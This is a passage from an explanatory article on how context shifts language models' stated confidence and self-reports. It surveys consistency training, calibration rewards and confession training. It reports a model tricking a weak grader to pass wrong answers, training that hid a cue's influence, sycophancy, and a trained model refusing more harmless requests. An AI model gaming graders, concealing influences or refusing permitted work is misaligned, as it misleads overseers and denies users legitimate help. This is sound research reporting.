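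Models' denials of consciousness depend on context too. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) tested 115 models and found that a denial in the first turn best predicted one in the third. Models that chose to write about consciousness in the second turn were less likely to deny it afterwards. A trained denial is therefore no better evidence about a model's inner state than a claim drawn out by a prompt.

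Comparing base models with versions given different later training would help measure the effect of training. It would be much harder to show that the models were reporting a real state. Lindsey could inject the concept of bread and check whether the model's report changed, because he knew what he had injected. There is no accepted way to switch a model's experience on or off, or to measure it without relying on the model's reports.

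## How can confidence be measured and made steadier when context moves it?

Researchers can test a model's stated confidence more easily than its reports of experience, because they can check its answers against the facts. Most experiments so far have varied only one or two kinds of context. Testing all these variations on the same set of questions would show which kinds change a particular model's confidence and by how much.

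### A procedure for one model

The questions need known answers, and they should range from easy to hard so that confidence can both rise and fall. For each question, the model gives its best guess and rates its confidence in that guess. It then decides separately whether to submit the answer or abstain. Asking for a guess even when the model would abstain keeps every question in the averages.

1. Ask each question alone in a new conversation. Do this twice, to see how much the results vary when the context stays the same.
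2. Continue the conversation with a neutral request to answer again. Run this with the model's first answer blanked out, with it visible, and with it visible but attributed to another model.
3. Start new conversations and put a passage before the question: irrelevant text, a passage supporting a wrong answer, or a passage containing the right one. Keep the passages about equally long.
4. Return to the conversation with the visible first answer, and replace the neutral request with one that agrees or disagrees without giving a reason.

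The version with the hidden answer measures the effect of asking twice. Making the answer visible changes only whether the model can see it, and then attributing it to another model changes only its apparent author. Irrelevant text measures the effect of extra length alone, so it is the right baseline for the other two passages. The neutral request is the baseline for agreement and opposition.

These are invented results for 100 questions. "Right" counts best guesses, including those the model chose not to send:

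| Condition | Compared with | Right | Abstained | Mean confidence | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Unwarranted shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | – | 60 | 20 | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| First answer hidden | Question alone | 60 | 21 | 0.68 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| First answer visible | First answer hidden | 60 | 10 | 0.82 | +0.14 | 0 | +0.14 |
| Attributed to another model | First answer hidden | 61 | 18 | 0.72 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
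| Irrelevant text | Question alone | 57 | 16 | 0.74 | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| Misleading text | Irrelevant text | 35 | 8 | 0.78 | +0.04 | −0.22 | +0.26 |
| Relevant text | Irrelevant text | 88 | 4 | 0.90 | +0.16 | +0.31 | −0.15 |
| Agreeing follow-up | First answer visible | 60 | 6 | 0.88 | +0.06 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Opposing follow-up | First answer visible | 52 | 24 | 0.61 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.13 |

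Relevant text and the model's own visible answer raised confidence by similar amounts, but only the relevant text made the model more accurate. Misleading text hardly changed confidence, but it produced the largest unwarranted shift because confidence should have fallen a lot. Opposition reduced the model's overconfidence from 0.22 to 0.09, but the model also lost eight right answers.

### Noise, option order and misleading averages

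Some of these differences could be chance. Irrelevant text lowered accuracy by 0.03, perhaps because the model lost 5 right answers and gained 2. Both conditions use the same questions, so the standard error depends on how many answers changed. With b answers lost, c gained and n questions, it is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{7 - \frac{9}{100}} \approx 0.026$$

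A fall of 0.03 is barely more than one standard error, so it's weak evidence. If misleading text turned 25 right answers wrong and 3 wrong answers right, the standard error would be 0.048, and the fall of 0.22 would be far too large to be explained by chance. Four times as many questions would halve both standard errors. The unwarranted shift needs its own standard error, which researchers can calculate from the shift on each question.

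Rewording the request for a confidence rating also changes the rating. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used equivalent prompts to ask models from two families how confident they were in the same fixed answers to 100 trivia questions. Confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of decisions flipped at a threshold of 0.8. A shift of 0.03, like the one for the attributed answer, means little unless it persists across several wordings.

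Changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also distort measured confidence, because a model may favour a particular letter or position. The order should stay the same within each comparison. Researchers can then repeat the comparison with the options rotated, so that each one appears equally often in each position. They shouldn't reorder the options partway through a conversation, because an earlier "My answer is b" would then refer to a different option.

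Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose some text raises confidence in 40 wrong answers by 0.15 and lowers it in 60 right answers by 0.10. Mean confidence and accuracy stay the same, so the unwarranted shift is zero, but confidence has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This would usually show up as a lower AUROC.

Averaging confidence over only the answers that the model sends causes a different problem, because the average can change when the model withholds more answers. In the first row of the table, the 80 answers it sent might have a mean confidence of 0.77 and the 20 it withheld a mean of 0.42. If the model first sent all 100 and then withheld those 20, the average would rise from 0.70 to 0.77 even if its confidence in every answer stayed the same.

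If a cue moves a model towards the suggested answer on half the questions and away from it on the other half, the model picks that answer as often as before, even though every answer changed. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, deal with this cancellation by counting changes in each direction. But they take only one sample per prompt, so some changes will be random. A model that picks the suggested answer 30% of the time, with or without the cue, will still appear to move towards it on 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of questions. Asking each question twice without the cue shows how often answers change at random.

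### Checks for users who can't see probabilities

Most users can't run this procedure, but they can copy a question into a new conversation, which removes the model's earlier answer and any argument about it. When shown its own false claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends a new conversation for reviewing finished work. It hypothesizes that a model overlooks errors in text presented as its own, but doesn't test this directly. A new conversation can't correct a false date that the model learned in training. It also removes useful context, so it helps to copy over any relevant documents without the earlier answer.

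A user can also paste the answer into the new conversation and ask whether it is right, without saying who wrote it. Tsui found that models correct planted errors much more often in a user's message than in their own turn. This gap, called a blind spot, also appeared in commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged 62.8% on tasks outside mathematics.

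This check works much less well on natural errors. At the rates Tsui measured, a user who checked 30 of them could expect to catch one to three. Those rates also don't show how many correct answers the check would reject. Attributing the answer to another model could make such rejections more common, since that label lowered models' ratings of equally good work. Presenting the answer as the user's own could instead make the model more likely to agree with it.

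Asking a model the same question several times shows which answers vary. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, agreement with three further answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 for the two model families. The confidence a model stated with its answer did better, at 0.956 and 0.937, and combining the two signals brought no reliable benefit. These figures are imprecise because the two models made only nine and eight errors. Stated confidence also did far better in these tests than on the hard SimpleQA questions, where it was close to chance.

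Repetition fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. The further answers all agreed with four of the nine errors from one model and two of the eight from the other. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that stayed the same in all 15 random samples. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, their other errors became much rarer, but these consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

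A measure based on disagreement between samples detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but managed only 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent errors. The low score is largely built into the test, because the samples for consistent errors didn't disagree. Asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well for consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent ones. This result is more worrying because it means that a model will often endorse a mistake it repeats.

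Asking a different company's model may help more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B made consistently. Llama could still be wrong in the other cases, but a disagreement would at least give the user a reason to check.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Developers can also try to make the model itself steadier. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested two ways to do this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025). In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), they had a model answer a plain question, then added a cue such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A was wrong, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response anyway. In activation consistency training (ACT), they trained the model's activations on the prompt with the cue to match those on the plain prompt,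 at the final tokens that the two prompts share.

The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and its accuracy on the same exam, MMLU, without suggestions:

| Model | Avoided the suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
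| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods made the Gemma models considerably steadier, with little effect on accuracy in most cases. Gemini, which had less room to improve, gained less. Training on the model's own responses mattered, since Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

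Consistency training can't teach a model a better answer, because the target is whatever the model would have said without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately made seven open models sycophantic or otherwise misaligned and then applied several forms of consistency training. BCT increased the sycophantic models' rate of agreeing with wrong answers by an average of 10.0 percentage points, and ACT increased it by 18.8. Africa and Mani say their results differ from Google DeepMind's because Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered plain questions without sycophancy. In Africa and Mani's Llama comparison, consistency training greatly increased sycophancy in the base models but had almost no net effect in the instruction-tuned ones.

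Consistency training can also hide the influence of a cue. Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b with BCT on one kind of misleading cue and tested them on six. BCT reduced how often the trained cue changed an answer. But when a cue still changed an answer, the responses mentioned it much less often than before training. BCT also made gpt-oss-20b more susceptible to the only multi-turn cue.

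Their alternative, rate matching, bases the reward only on which answer the model picks, not on the rest of the response. Suppose a model picks the suggested answer in 40% of samples with the cue and 5% without it. A response that picks the suggestion gets a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.40), or −0.21, and any other response gets +0.14. On cues outside the training data, the method improved Llama as much as BCT did and gpt-oss more, without making the models significantly less likely to mention those cues. It needed only 64 training questions, versus at least 2,000 for BCT, but the researchers had to sample 128 responses to each version of each question.

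### The cost of ignoring corrections

The user's suggestions in the Google DeepMind tests for sycophancy were always wrong, like the arguments in the persuasion experiment by Huang and colleagues, so a model could do well by ignoring every suggestion. How much harm this would do in ordinary use depends on how often users are right.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Users object to 20 of its right answers and supply the correct answer to 30 of its wrong ones. A model that always gives way ends with 70 right answers (60 − 20 + 30), while one that never does stays at 60. If users object to 40 right answers and correct only 10 wrong ones, the model that always gives way ends with 30. A model that can weigh each objection would beat both, but training it would require examples where the user is right and examples where the user is wrong.

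Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. Their separate experiment on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, gives some reason for concern. BCT reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also reduced the share of harmless, jailbreak-like requests that Gemini answered from 98.1% to 73.1%. With milder training settings, Gemini answered more of these harmless requests, and the researchers expect that adding examples of harmless requests would help. Neither experiment measured how often the trained models accepted a valid correction.

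### Rewarding calibration

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models often gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for poor confidence ratings. Unlike the scoring rules that researchers announced in prompts, this one changes the model's weights. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

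$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at that confidence but only 0.04 at 0.2. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, which gives p². The best strategy is therefore to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its probability honestly. Without the points for correctness, a model trained only on the penalty could earn the highest possible score by deliberately giving wrong answers at zero confidence.

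Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that came with eight passages, and removed none, one or both of the two needed to answer. The training rewarded the model for adjusting its confidence to the evidence in its context. On new questions of this kind, the model was 62.1% accurate and had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.03. With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy was 63.0% and the error was 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model was still overconfident on unfamiliar material, and its confidence in conflicting answers to the same question could add up to more than 1.

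The training prompt told the model to analyse its uncertainty before rating its confidence, but this analysis was not the main cause of the improvement. Without it, the calibration error on the training task rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When Damani and colleagues added the same analysis to the ordinarily trained model, its error was still 0.34.

In a later test, the calibration reward lowered accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, applied it to Qwen3 8B, which scored 32.8% on one set of competition problems, against 40.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the changes that improve its accuracy conflict with those that improve its calibration. Averaged over five sets of maths problems, the difference in accuracy was much smaller, at 56.5% against 57.4%, while the calibration error fell from 0.372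 to 0.139. Asking the model to rate its confidence seems to have lowered accuracy more than the reward did. The ordinarily trained model scored 60.4% when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities instead.

Ma and colleagues avoided most of this drawback by rewarding the answer and the confidence rating separately. They rewarded the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence rating for matching a mix of that answer's correctness and the success rate over several attempts. Accuracy averaged 60.8% and the calibration error was 0.128.

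*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* identifies another limit of these rewards, which is that the model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. If it nearly always writes 0.9, it gets few chances to learn that 0.5 would have earned more. The tests by Damani and Ma also measured calibration without an objecting user or a visible earlier answer. They show that training can greatly improve the rating, but not that the rating would stay accurate over a long conversation.

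### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding a separate report instead. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises this work by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in which a model answers a question and then writes a "confession" about its answer. A judge model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting to a shortcut.

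In one of OpenAI's experiments, a model learned to trick a weak grader into accepting answers with the wrong number of words. The model kept using the trick, but by the end of training it admitted this in its confessions. OpenAI didn't run the same training without rewarding confessions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in their accuracy came from the reward.

It is also uncertain whether the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it. OpenAI examined the inaccurate confessions from before and after training and found no deliberate omissions. The trained model may simply have been more thorough. To test honesty, researchers would need a case where the untrained model hides something it could report.

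Newer work tests whether models trained to report on themselves reveal anything that researchers couldn't get from the training data. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), models had learned a broad bad habit from narrow examples, such as obvious lies. After self-report training, a model could describe the habit in general terms ("I give false information") rather than only repeat an example about the moon being made of cheese. Models without this training gave no correct reports.

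A model can also say it does things it doesn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how ordinary models answered questions about four traits that nobody had trained into them, including a habit of inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have these traits in 17.5% to 20% of its replies, while two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%.

When real faults are rare, even a modest rate of false confessions can make most confessions false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers involve a shortcut and the model confesses to 45 of them. If it also confesses falsely on 20% of the other 950 answers, it produces 190 false confessions, and only 19% of all its confessions are true. With a false-confession rate of 2.5%, about 65% are true.
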